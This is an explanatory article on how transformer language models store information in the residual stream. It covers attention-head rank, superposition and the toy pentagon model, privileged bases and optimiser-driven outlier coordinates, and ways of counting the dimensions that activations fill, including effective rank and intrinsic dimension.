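# How transformers store information in the residual stream: few directions, many directions, and superposition

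## The residual stream, features and superposition

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token at each position. At each position, one vector, called the residual stream, runs through the model's whole stack of layers, and every layer reads from it and adds something to it. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many interpretability studies, this vector consists of 768 numbers. This count is the width of the stream, written d.

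A layer can pass information to later layers only through those d numbers. A piece of information, such as the identity of the previous token or the fact that the text is in French, might lie along a single direction (a unit vector in the stream) or need a subspace, meaning all the linear combinations of several directions. Some experiments find single pieces of information in subspaces of one to three dimensions. Others find that the stream as a whole uses nearly all its dimensions and appears to hold more separate pieces of information than it has dimensions. Both can be true of the same model, and much of the difficulty is in telling which of the two a given experiment bears on.

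### A running sum

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of the stream on which later work builds. The stream at a position starts out as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table (GPT-2 also adds a vector for the position). Each layer then contributes through two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one position to another. The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, is a block of neurons that works on one position at a time. Both kinds multiply the stream by a matrix to get their input, do their computation, multiply the result by another matrix and add the product back. After any layer, then:

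stream = embedding + outputs of all heads so far + outputs of all MLPs so far

Components also read from the residual stream linearly, so each component's input is an exact sum of one contribution from each earlier component that writes to the stream. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses this to chart, from the weights alone, which components could write to which others.

Before each layer reads from the residual stream, layer normalisation rescales the vector by an amount that depends on the input. Elhage and colleagues fold the fixed part of this operation into the neighbouring matrices and treat the rest as a varying multiplier. The vector is still a sum of contributions, but those that pass through different layers are harder to compare in size.

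The stream also has no preferred axes. Rotating it would not change the model's behavior if every matrix that reads from it or writes to it were rotated to match. So there is no reason to expect coordinate 317 to mean anything on its own, and a direction counts as one direction even if it involves all 768 coordinates.

Information added to the stream stays there unless a later component writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues suggest that some components may do this. Some MLP neurons had output weights pointing nearly opposite to their input weights, and some heads that mostly attended to the current token seemed to subtract what they read. They note that these components might delete information only in some contexts.

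### What one attention head can read and write

An attention head in GPT-2 small has four matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V each reduce the 768 numbers of the stream to 64, and W_O expands 64 numbers back to 768. To produce its output at position i, the head computes a query W_Q·xᵢ from the stream at that position, and a key W_K·xⱼ from the stream at each position j up to and including i. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score for that key's position, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the values W_V·xⱼ, multiplies it by W_O, and adds the result to the stream at position i.

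The matrices act only in pairs. The score between two positions is xᵢᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)xⱼ, up to a constant, so the product W_QᵀW_K (the QK matrix) determines how strongly the head attends from one position to another. The product W_O·W_V (the OV matrix) determines what information the head moves between them. Each product is a 768 × 768 matrix, but its rank (the number of independent directions it can write to) is at most 64, because the head's intermediate vectors have only 64 entries. A head in GPT-2 small therefore reads from at most 64 dimensions of the stream for each of its query, key and value, and writes to at most 64.

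Two attention heads can communicate through the residual stream to perform induction, which means copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. For example, if a text contains the name "Dursley", split into "D", "urs" and "ley", and "D" then appears again, induction predicts "urs". In the two-layer, attention-only models that Elhage and colleagues studied, a first-layer head attends to the previous token and writes its identity into the stream, so the stream at the earlier "urs" records that "D" came before it. A second-layer head uses this information to build its keys. Its query for the current "D" therefore matches the key at "urs", and the head copies "urs" forward as the prediction. The mechanism worked even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help.

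The information that the earlier head passes to the later one occupies a subspace of the residual stream. The architecture alone doesn't determine the subspace's dimension, which could be anywhere from 1 to 64.

### Singular value decomposition

A head's rank can be at most 64, and even a head with rank 64 might put nearly all its strength into three directions and very little into the other 61. Singular value decomposition (SVD) shows how the strength is spread. It breaks any matrix into a sum of pieces, each of which reads along one direction, multiplies by a number called the singular value, and writes along another direction. The reading directions are all perpendicular to each other, and so are the writing directions. The number of nonzero singular values is the rank.

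Imagine a stream of only three dimensions and a head whose OV matrix has the rows (5, 3, 0), (4, 0, 0) and (2, 6, 0). The entries show no obvious pattern. The decomposition is:

| Reads along | Singular value | Writes along |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 8.49 | (2, 1, 2)/3 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | 4.24 | (1, 2, −2)/3 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | nothing |

You can check the top row by hand. The matrix turns the input (1, 1, 0) into (8, 4, 8), which is four times (2, 1, 2) and so has length 12. The input has length √2, so the matrix stretches it by a factor of 12/√2, or about 8.49. The matrix has rank two. The third coordinate of the head's input doesn't affect its output, which always lies in the plane spanned by the two writing directions.

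The squares of the singular values, 72 and 18, add up to 90, as do the squares of the matrix entries. By that measure the stronger piece makes up 80% of the matrix. Keeping only that piece gives a rank-one matrix with rows (4, 4, 0), (2, 2, 0) and (4, 4, 0). Whether the missing 20% matters depends partly on how often the stream points in the direction that was dropped. That has to be measured from data, because a singular value gives only the strength of the head's response to an input along its direction.

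### Why the writers have to share

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Each head writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. That adds up to 9,216 dimensions, but the stream has only 768, enough for 12 such subspaces without overlap. The first layer's 12 heads could therefore fill the stream, and heads in later layers would then have to reuse the same directions. The embeddings also take up space in the stream before any head writes to it.

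The MLPs add far more writing directions. Each MLP has 3,072 neurons, four times the width of the stream, and each neuron writes along its own direction. Over 12 layers, that adds 36,864 directions, for a total of 46,080, or 60 for every dimension of the stream. Elhage and colleagues make the same calculation for a hypothetical 50-layer model. Halfway up, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the stream has to carry their outputs to just as many neurons in the later layers.

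So the subspaces can't all be perpendicular to each other, and some must overlap. But a subspace of 64 dimensions is small in a stream of 768, and Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads can easily use subspaces that don't overlap. They also found that the token embeddings in their wider models were concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest available for other information.

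The count has a more serious limitation. It adds up what the components *could* write. A head may use only a few of its 64 dimensions, several heads may write the same information along the same direction, and one component may clear a direction before another fills it. None of that requires the stream to hold more than 768 different things at once. The bandwidth argument gives a reason to suspect that it does, and no more than that. (Elhage and colleagues did suspect it. Their passage on bandwidth already describes the neurons as communicating "in superposition".)

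### More features than dimensions

Nine months later, a group with many of the same members investigated that suspicion directly in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). They use the idea of a feature, which is roughly a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French", with a value for each input. They consider three definitions of the term without fully committing to any. Their working assumption is that each feature has a direction, and that an activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value.

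A space of 768 dimensions has room for 768 perpendicular directions. If there are more features than dimensions, some of their directions overlap, and a reader that takes the dot product with one feature's direction also picks up part of the others. This error is called interference. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, along overlapping directions, in such a way that a reader can still recover each value within a stated error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), requires that last condition. This seems right, because any number of overlapping directions can fit in a space, but they are only useful for storage if the values can be recovered.

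The toy model tests whether training produces such an arrangement. Its input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with some fixed probability, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1. The model squeezes the list into a shorter vector and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here h has m numbers, with m < n. Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and Wᵀh gives the dot product of h with each of these directions. The bias b shifts each result, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

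Without the ReLU, the model stores the m most important features along perpendicular directions and drops the rest, however rarely the features occur. With the ReLU, it does the same as long as most features are active most of the time. When the features become sparse (each is usually zero), it starts to store additional ones along overlapping directions. With two dimensions and five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs, the best solution is five directions spaced 72° apart, forming a regular pentagon.

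In the pentagon, suppose every direction has length 1, there is no bias, and only feature 1 is active, with value 1. The reading is 1 along feature 1's own direction, cos 72° = 0.31 along each of the two neighbouring directions, and cos 144° = −0.81 along each of the other two. The ReLU correctly sets the negative readings to zero. A bias of −0.31 would also remove the false readings on the neighbours, but it would reduce feature 1's own reading to 0.69. The trained models have a slight negative bias, and their directions are slightly longer than 1 to compensate.

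If features 1 and 3 are both active with value 1, again without a bias, the readout for each is only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The readout for feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The sum of the two active directions points exactly along feature 2's direction, so no readout method can distinguish this input from one in which feature 2 alone is active with value 0.62.

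Sparsity makes such errors rare because features are seldom active together. If five independent features are each active 5% of the time, two or more are active on about 2.3% of inputs. If each is active half the time, that rises to 81%, and the pentagon would encode them poorly.

The ReLU matters just as much, as an even smaller example from Shi and colleagues shows. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension in opposite directions, so h = f₁ − f₂. One ReLU recovers f₁ from the positive side and another recovers f₂ from the negative side, and they fail only when both features are active. If each feature is active 5% of the time, this decoder accounts for about 95% of the variance of each. The best linear readout accounts for only half, no matter how rare the features are. A failed linear probe (a linear readout fitted to test for a property) is therefore weak evidence that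 the information is missing.

It is less certain how much of this carries over to language models. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results of the toy model from Elhage and colleagues' 2022 paper. But the experimenters write the toy model's list of features themselves, and nobody has such a list for GPT-2. Elhage and colleagues think superposition probably occurs in real networks, but they are much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes. To look for features in a trained model, researchers mostly use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as the sum of a few of them.

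The pentagon also shows how little a low rank settles. Its matrix W has rank two, and it carries five features.

### Two meanings of "distributed"

A "distributed" representation is not necessarily in superposition, though the two terms are easily confused. In the weakest sense, a feature is distributed if it involves many coordinates. Shi and colleagues give the example of two perpendicular directions in a plane, each lying along one neuron. After a 45° rotation, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. Because the residual stream's axes are arbitrary, we should expect nearly every direction in it to look spread out like this, so a feature that involves all 768 coordinates is not evidence of superposition.

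In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) distinguishes composition from superposition, two ideas that the term "distributed representation" can refer to. He borrows his examples from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, who in 1989 compared several ways on-off neurons could represent coloured shapes. Four colours and four shapes give 16 kinds of object.

A local code has 16 neurons, one for each combination of colour and shape. A compositional code has eight, four for colours and four for shapes, so a red square activates the "red" and "square" neurons. This code is distributed in that two independent features together describe one object, but it is not in superposition because each feature has its own neuron. A dense code uses four neurons and gives each of the 16 combinations its own on-off pattern. It is also distributed, but the patterns overlap heavily, and in general no weighted sum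 of the neurons picks out "red".

(The local code has a trap of its own. A linear probe for "red" would succeed on it perfectly, by adding up the four red neurons, although Olah would not say that the code has a "red" feature at all.)

Composition and superposition compete for the same patterns of neuron activity. Four on-off neurons have 16 patterns. Four yes-or-no features that combine freely use all 16, and so do 16 objects that never appear together. In general, m such neurons can represent m freely combining features or 2ᵐ mutually exclusive ones, so a code that holds more features must let them combine less freely. The features of language probably fall in between. They do combine, but only a few are active at any moment, and most possible combinations rarely occur. The patterns those combinations would have needed are free for other uses. In the pentagon, for example, feature 2 takes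 the place in the plane that the combination of features 1 and 3 would have occupied.

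## Stating which question is being asked

Whether a transformer stores information along few directions or many is really four questions, and one model can give a different answer to each:

- How many dimensions do all the activations fill? This is about the whole stream at one layer, over a given set of texts.
- How many dimensions does one component use to inform another? This is about a pair of components, such as the two heads that perform induction.
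- How many dimensions carry one variable causally? The variable is a single piece of information, say whether the subject of a sentence is plural. The dimensions are the ones you would have to change to make the model behave as if the variable had another value.
- How many features does the stream store per dimension? This needs a count of features as well as a count of dimensions.

In a hypothetical model, activations fill all 768 dimensions of the residual stream. An early head writes "the subject is plural" along two directions. A later head reads the first to choose the verb, and another head reads the second to choose a pronoun. Each channel has one dimension, but the variable has two, because changing only the first direction would alter the verb and not the pronoun. If the stream holds 5,000 features, it stores about 6.5 per dimension. The numbers 768, one, two and 6.5 are compatible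 because they measure different things.

Published figures can be just as far apart. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied 18 models and counted fewer than 20 effective dimensions among thousands. The count includes the direction that sets the predicted token's score and the directions along which activations differ most across a set of short-answer prompts. The procedure can return at most 25 dimensions (one, plus two groups of up to 12), so no model could have scored in the hundreds. Intervening on the rest of the stream also changed the text the models wrote. The figure therefore describes how activations differ across certain prompts and doesn't estimate how many dimensions a model uses.

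### Rank does not decide superposition

The rank of the activations, meaning the number of independent directions they span, is not enough to determine whether features are in superposition. Four arrangements of features in a stream of width 768 show why a low rank is not evidence against superposition and a high rank is not evidence for it.

| | No superposition | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Low rank | Two perpendicular features: rank 2, one feature per dimension | Five features in one plane: rank 2, 2.5 features per dimension |
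| Full rank | 768 perpendicular features: rank 768, one feature per dimension | 5,000 nearly perpendicular features: rank 768, about 6.5 features per dimension |

If activations are sums of feature directions, each feature can add at most one to the rank. A rank of 768 therefore means there are at least 768 features, but it doesn't limit how many more there could be.

The five features in a plane form the same pentagon as before, with the stream's other 766 dimensions left empty. They outnumber the dimensions of the plane but not those of the stream. Dividing by 2 gives 2.5 features per dimension, while dividing by 768 gives 0.0065, so a features-per-dimension figure means little unless you know which number of dimensions was the divisor.

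Directions alone don't store information, so we need to check whether the 5,000 features can be read out. Shi and colleagues quote a bound showing that any 5,000 unit vectors in 768 dimensions must include two whose dot product is at least 0.033 in absolute value. Random directions are close to this bound, with a typical dot product of 0.036. If exactly 20 features are on at a time, each with value 1, the dot product with a feature's direction is about 1 when the feature is on and about 0 when it's off, with a typical error of 0.16 in both cases. A readout that outputs 1 when the dot product exceeds 0.65, and 0 otherwise, has a mean squared error of about 2% of each feature's variance, compared with about 85% for the best linear readout. These features are therefore readable and in superposition.

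Low-rank channels don't imply a low-rank stream either. If 256 channels have three dimensions each and don't overlap, together they fill all 768. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other. If a tenth of those pairs had one direction each, there would be about 950 directions, more than the 768 that can be linearly independent. So the finding that a channel is one-dimensional and the finding that the activations fill the stream may both be right.

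### Directions and coordinates

Another mistake is to count coordinates when the question is about dimensions. For example, a vector whose 768 entries all equal 1/√768, or about 0.036, has length 1 and defines a single direction. A feature with value 10 along that direction changes every coordinate by about 0.36. Someone counting "active" coordinates would find 768 small changes, even though the feature uses only one dimension.

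(In GPT-2 this particular vector would be a poor place to store anything. Its layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which removes exactly the part of the stream that lies along the equal-entry vector. Give half of the entries a minus sign and the mean is zero, so later components can read the feature.)

The number of dimensions that a set of changes spans, called its rank, depends on how the coordinates change together. If three inputs change three coordinates by (1, 2, 2), (2, 4, 4) and (−1, −2, −2), all the changes are multiples of (1, 2, 2), so the rank is one. If the three coordinates vary independently, the rank is three, even though the same number of coordinates change.

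### Privileged bases

A basis is privileged if something in the model or its training makes the coordinate axes special compared with other directions. MLP neurons have a privileged basis because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. By the argument about rotation, the residual stream should not have one. According to *ARO* (2026), that argument holds exactly for models with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size. The scales that many normalisation layers learn for each coordinate are an exception, as *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) points out, but one can usually fold them into the neighbouring matrices first.

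Tim Dettmers found that some coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate, although by this argument none should stand out. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates reached absolute values above 6.

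They also wanted a test that didn't depend on a threshold, so they used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If features lie along random directions, the entries of an activation vector should look normally distributed, so their kurtosis should be about 3. For comparison, raising one of 768 normally distributed entries to 20 standard deviations increases the kurtosis to about 91. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the heavy tails depended on the coordinate axes.

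Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes. The outliers remained when the model used a normalisation with no preferred axes. Rounding errors were an unlikely cause, since rotating all of the trained model's matrices barely changed its loss. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. When all layers shared one rotation, the stream's kurtosis was about 3, but the heavy tails reappeared in the basis in which the layers did their computation. When every read and write had its own rotation, the tails almost vanished and the model trained equally well, so it doesn't need the outliers. The outliers seem to depend on many layers working in the same basis.

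That left Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, as the main suspected cause. Adam divides the update to each parameter by a running estimate of that parameter's gradient size. On the first step this makes every update the same size, so a gradient of (3, 1) gives a step along (1, 1). If you rotate the axes so that the first one points along the gradient, the step goes along the gradient itself, 27° from the other step. Plain gradient descent takes the same step in either case. Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved that Adam was responsible.

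Later experiments mostly support them. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories. Its kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the value for a normal distribution when they used Adam, but stayed near that value when they used gradient descent plus momentum. The second method needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Caples and Neuhaus call the demonstration conclusive.

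I would be slower to say so after Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*.

They trained GPT-2-style models of 130 million parameters and measured a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, against 3 to 5 with gradient descent. OrthoAdam, their variant that does Adam's rescaling in a randomly rotated basis, reduced it to 3.0 with almost no loss of performance. But those models also had a normalisation with a single learned scale and a modified softmax that lets a head attend to nothing. With OrthoAdam still in use, the kurtosis rose again to 188 with ordinary layer normalisation, 381 with RMSNorm with a scale for each coordinate, and 323 with ordinary softmax. So Adam is one of several sufficient causes. The softmax result is odd because softmax acts on attention scores, not on the stream's coordinates. In longer runs, most of the softmax effect was at the first token, where the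 kurtosis was 446, against 20 elsewhere.

The optimiser may also affect measured ranks. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) initialised two transformers to compute the same function, but rotated the query and key weights of each head in one of them. Gradient descent kept the two equivalent. Adam separated them at the first step, and their QK matrices ended up 56% apart. Adam also learned higher-rank attention updates than gradient descent did. These experiments concern the axes inside a head, not those of the residual stream, but they are a reason not to attribute a measured rank to the task alone.

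Outlier coordinates can distort the answers to the four questions. Suppose three coordinates are 20 times as large as the other 765. They hold 61% of the vector's squared length, so a measure based on size will make the stream look nearly three-dimensional. Outliers also make interventions hard to interpret. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that removing outlier coordinates lowers performance, which some researchers take as a sign that they encode knowledge about the task. Kaul and colleagues suspect that they are by-products of the optimiser, since the same coordinates are large whatever the input. The drop in performance doesn't settle this, because setting those three coordinates to zero would shorten the vector, and the next normalisation would then enlarge everything else by a factor of 1.6, which could itself lower performance.

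A privileged basis doesn't make directions comparable between models, either. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine training runs of Pythia-70m, a small open model, and found that their residual streams differed by what looked like a random rotation. A sparse autoencoder from one run reconstructed another run's activations less accurately than a constant would, until a single rotation aligned the two runs. If this holds for larger models, a list of directions from one run can't be carried over to another, although a count of dimensions can.

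### Overlap and a decoder

Since rotations change which coordinates respond to what, a definition of superposition should not depend on coordinates. Shi and colleagues take theirs from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. Fix a tolerance ε. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

1. The direction of every feature in the set has a nonzero dot product with that of at least one other.
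2. A single decoder recovers every feature in the set with R² ≥ 1 − ε, where R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the feature).

With the threshold reader, the 5,000 features pass at a tolerance of 5% and fail at 1%. The error is an average over inputs, so a set of features can pass even if the decoder fails completely on a few rare combinations.

The first condition rules out the rotated code from the previous section, where the features are perpendicular but the neurons are polysemantic (each responds to several unrelated features). Olah calls such a code a trivial kind of distributed representation, because rotating it back gives each feature its own neuron. No rotation can do that for five features in a plane, which has only two perpendicular directions.

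Overlap alone doesn't mean that features outnumber dimensions. For example, two features in a plane, one along (1, 0) and the other along (0.5, 0.87), are 60° apart and have a dot product of 0.5, yet a linear decoder recovers both exactly. It divides the second coordinate by 0.87 to get the second feature, then subtracts half of that from the first coordinate to get the first. This pair satisfies both conditions with only one feature per dimension. Shi and colleagues therefore also define the packing degree, the largest number of features that meet both conditions, divided by the width. Only a packing degree above 1 shows that a layer holds more features than dimensions, which is the sense of superposition that matters for storage. The packing degree also depends on the decoder, and features whose values are strongly correlated can meet both conditions with a linear decoder even when they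 outnumber the dimensions.

### What a claim has to state

A claim about how a model stores information should specify the model, the layer, the information and the texts over which it varies, which of the four dimension counts the claim refers to, the tolerance, and the control. Decoding a variable from three dimensions shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses those dimensions.

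Changing the tolerance alone can change the count. The small OV matrix in the previous section, with squared singular values of 72 and 18, has one dimension if you accept an error of 20% and two if you accept only 19%. The control provides a baseline for comparison. A random subspace of 64 dimensions contains, on average, 8.3% of the squared length of any vector in a stream of 768, so finding 10% of a signal's squared length in a head's 64-dimensional output space would be unremarkable.

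A complete claim might read as follows, with invented numbers: "In GPT-2 small, after layer 5, two dimensions at the verb's position causally carry whether the subject is singular or plural, in simple present-tense sentences. Replacing those two dimensions with their values from another sentence changes the verb's score at least 90% as much as replacing the whole vector does. For the best of 100 random two-dimensional subspaces, the figure is 4%."

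## Measuring how many dimensions the activations fill

The number of dimensions that all the activations fill is the easiest of the four counts to compute, and possibly the easiest to misread. Computing it again uses singular value decomposition, this time on a table of activations instead of a weight matrix. Each row of the table is the vector at one token, and the singular values measure how far the activations spread along each of d perpendicular directions.

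### From text to a spectrum

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on a large and varied sample of text, and store the vector at one site (the stream after a given layer, say, or one layer's attention output) for every token. This gives a matrix with n rows and d columns.
2. Centre it by subtracting the average row from every row.
3. Look for rows of extreme length and remove them.
4. Compute the singular values. Each one divided by √n is the standard deviation of the activations along its direction. The list from largest to smallest is the spectrum.
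5. Turn the spectrum into a single count.

A matrix can't have more independent directions than rows, so activations from 500 tokens can span at most 500 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, even if the model uses all of them. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected 10 million activations per site. For one site, they repeated the measurement on five separate samples of 10 million. The counts were all about 2,523 dimensions, with a standard deviation of only 0.4.

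Skipping the second step, centring, can badly distort the result. Suppose every activation is the sum of the same vector of length 20 and independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 along each of 768 directions. The shared vector carries no information about the input, but without centring it makes up two thirds of the total squared length. The participation ratio, a common way to count dimensions, is 2.2 for the raw matrix and 768 for the centred one.

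For the third step, Wang and colleagues drop activations whose length is more than five standard deviations from the mean length. This works on long documents but can fail without warning on short prompts, because very long vectors raise the standard deviation used to detect them. If these vectors are all about equally long and much longer than the rest, the rule removes them only when they make up less than one token in 26. One such vector at the start of each 1,024-token document lies about 32 standard deviations from the mean and is removed, but one at the start of each 17-token prompt lies only four away and stays in the data.

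### Choosing a count

Take a spectrum of only four singular values, 10, 1, 1 and 1. All four are nonzero, so the rank is 4, but nobody would say that the activations use four dimensions equally. The graded counts in common use disagree about how much the three weak directions should matter:

| Count | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | number of nonzero σ | 4 |
| Components for 99% of variance | smallest r whose top r values of σ² reach 99% of the total | 3 |
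| Effective rank | exp(−Σ p ln p), with p = σ/Σσ | 2.2 |
| The same with variances | exp(−Σ p ln p), with p = σ²/Σσ² | 1.18 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσ²)²/Σσ⁴ | 1.06 |
| Stable rank | Σσ²/(largest σ²) | 1.03 |

Dividing each singular value (10, 1, 1 and 1) by their sum, 13, gives one share of 0.77 and three of 0.077. The entropy of these shares is 0.20 + 3 × 0.197 = 0.79, so the effective rank is e to the power of 0.79, or about 2.2. If k singular values were equal and the rest zero, the effective rank would be exactly k. The participation ratio uses the variances 100, 1, 1 and 1, so it is 103²/10,003, or about 1.06.

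These counts can differ greatly in a wide stream. If three of 768 directions are 20 times as strong as the rest, as with the outlier coordinates in the previous section, the effective rank is 664 and the participation ratio is 8. The participation ratio is better for estimating how many directions hold most of the variance. The effective rank is better for estimating how many directions vary enough to carry information, a purpose for which the participation ratio is nearly useless here. Neither count shows whether any later component reads those directions.

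Papers do not use the term "effective rank" consistently. *ResBM* (Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the quantity that the table lists as stable rank, and that formula would give 1.03 for the small spectrum instead of 2.2. Two published effective ranks are comparable only if they use the same formula.

### Intrinsic dimension

All of these counts concern flat subspaces. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube takes up three dimensions, but two coordinates are enough to locate any point on it, so its *intrinsic dimension* is two. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) defines intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of coordinates needed to specify a data point approximately without losing information.

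The usual estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances from each activation to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In D dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as r to the power of D, so the second neighbour is more than x times as far away as the nearest with probability x⁻ᴰ. The median ratio of the two distances is therefore 2 on a line but only 1.07 in ten dimensions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates D as n/Σ ln μ, where μ is this ratio for each of n points.

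In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024), Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues compared this estimate with a linear count, the number of components needed to explain 99% of the variance. They measured the residual stream at the last token of each of 10,000 sequences, in Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and in two other models. The intrinsic dimension was around ten and the linear dimension around a thousand. Across models of different widths, the linear dimension grew in proportion to the width, while the intrinsic dimension stayed about the same. Their main texts were 17-word sentences from an artificial grammar with at most 12 independent word choices, so an intrinsic dimension near ten might just reflect the grammar. But the pattern also held on ordinary text from the Pile, a large public corpus.

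A low intrinsic dimension, such as ten, is compatible with superposition and with activations that span the whole residual stream, so it doesn't show that ten directions are enough. If exactly one of 5,000 features in a layer is active at a time, with varying strength, the activations lie on 5,000 line segments that meet at one point. With enough samples, the intrinsic dimension is one, because a single number locates a point on its segment. Yet the linear rank is 768, the full width of the stream, and there are more than six features per dimension.

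### Attention outputs and the rest of the stream

Wang and colleagues compared the attention output (the combined output of all heads in a layer), the MLP output and the stream after the layer. In most of their measurements, the effective rank of the attention output was about 60% of the width, against about 90% for MLP outputs and the stream. Their main example is layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width of 4,096. The effective rank there was about 2,500 for the attention output and about 3,600 for the stream.

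They also tested how many dimensions the model needs at each site. They projected the activations onto the strongest r directions, ran the rest of the model, and compared its prediction loss with the original loss and the loss after setting the whole activation to zero. Recovering 99% of the gap between those two losses took 1,602 of the 4,096 dimensions (39.1%) for attention outputs, 3,903 (95.3%) for MLP outputs and 3,969 (96.9%) for the residual stream.

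The same percentage represents a different increase in loss at each site. Zeroing the stream removes everything the model has computed at a position, while zeroing one layer's attention output leaves the rest of the sum in place. As a made-up example, if zeroing the stream raised the loss by 10 and zeroing the attention output raised it by 0.05, the remaining 1% would be 0.1 for the stream and 0.0005 for the attention output. So the attention output probably meets a much stricter standard with less than half of the dimensions, which makes the contrast stronger than the percentages alone show.

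Measurements from the middle layers of other models mostly agree, with a conspicuous exception:

| Model and texts | Attention output | MLP output | Stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, mixed English | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Pythia-160m, mixed English | 434 (57%) | 594 (77%) | 662 (86%) |
| Pythia-2.8b, mixed English | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |
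| Qwen3-8B, code | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |

In the last two rows, the stream has a lower effective rank than the attention output. A narrow set of texts could explain the result for code, but not the result for Qwen3-4B, which came from the same general corpus as most of the other rows. The 90% figure for the stream is common but not universal, so it is worth measuring in any new model.

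Why should attention outputs in particular be low-rank? Take a layer whose heads have concatenated outputs Z, so that the attention output is ZW_O. Along a direction e, its variance is:

variance of ZW_O along e = |W_O e|² × (variance of Z along W_O e)

A direction can therefore be weak because the heads' outputs vary little, or because the output matrix barely writes to it. Wang and colleagues found that the spectrum followed that of Z in the strongest directions, but that the steep fall among the weakest directions came mainly from W_O. They attribute this fall to overlap between the heads' subspaces. The heads of one layer in GPT-2 small have just enough dimensions between them to fill the stream, so if two heads write to the same directions, there are other directions that no head writes to.

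Attention outputs still occupy far more than a few directions. Sixty percent of 4,096 dimensions is about 2,460, and even the 1,602 dimensions that recover the loss are hundreds of times more than the one to three that some studies find for a single piece of information. Those studies also measure only one channel or one variable, while the larger figures cover everything that 32 heads write across all kinds of text.

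### Dead features

Because attention outputs have a low effective rank, many features in sparse autoencoders trained on them end up useless. Wang and colleagues call a feature dead if it never activates over 10 million tokens. They trained autoencoders with 32,768 features on Llama-3.1-8B, with 64 features active per token. On the attention outputs of layers 7, 15 and 23, 76%, 55% and 57% of the features were dead, compared with 0.06%, 8% and 0.09% on the residual stream after the same layers.

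A likely reason is that training usually starts each feature from a random direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has on average only 19% of its squared length in the 768 directions where the activations vary most. The rest lies where the activations hardly vary, so the feature responds too weakly to be among the 64 active ones. Features that are never active don't get updated.

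As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose projecting the initial directions onto the strongest part of the spectrum, usually the top 768 dimensions. In dictionaries of 32,768 features with 50 active per token, this reduced the average number of dead features from 16,144 to 4. Projecting onto random subspaces made the results worse, so the choice of subspace matters as well as its size. With a million features, the projection alone still left many dead. Combining it with SparseAdam, an optimiser that updates a feature only when it is active, reduced the share of dead features from 87% to below 1%.

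Effective rank can't fully explain how many features are dead. With 32 features active per token, 46% of the features for the stream after layer 15 were dead, compared with 0.26% after layer 23, even though the effective ranks were almost the same (3,611 and 3,634). Wang and colleagues leave the cause of this difference open.

### When variance misleads

Every linear count so far depends on variance, which is a poor guide to what the model uses when a few activations are enormous. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) repeats the standard definition of a massive activation, a value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median magnitude. Such values occur at very few tokens, often the first, and in very few fixed coordinates. They vary little between inputs, and *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that they act as fixed but important biases.

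Centring doesn't remove them, because it subtracts the average over all tokens, and they are nearly constant only at particular tokens.

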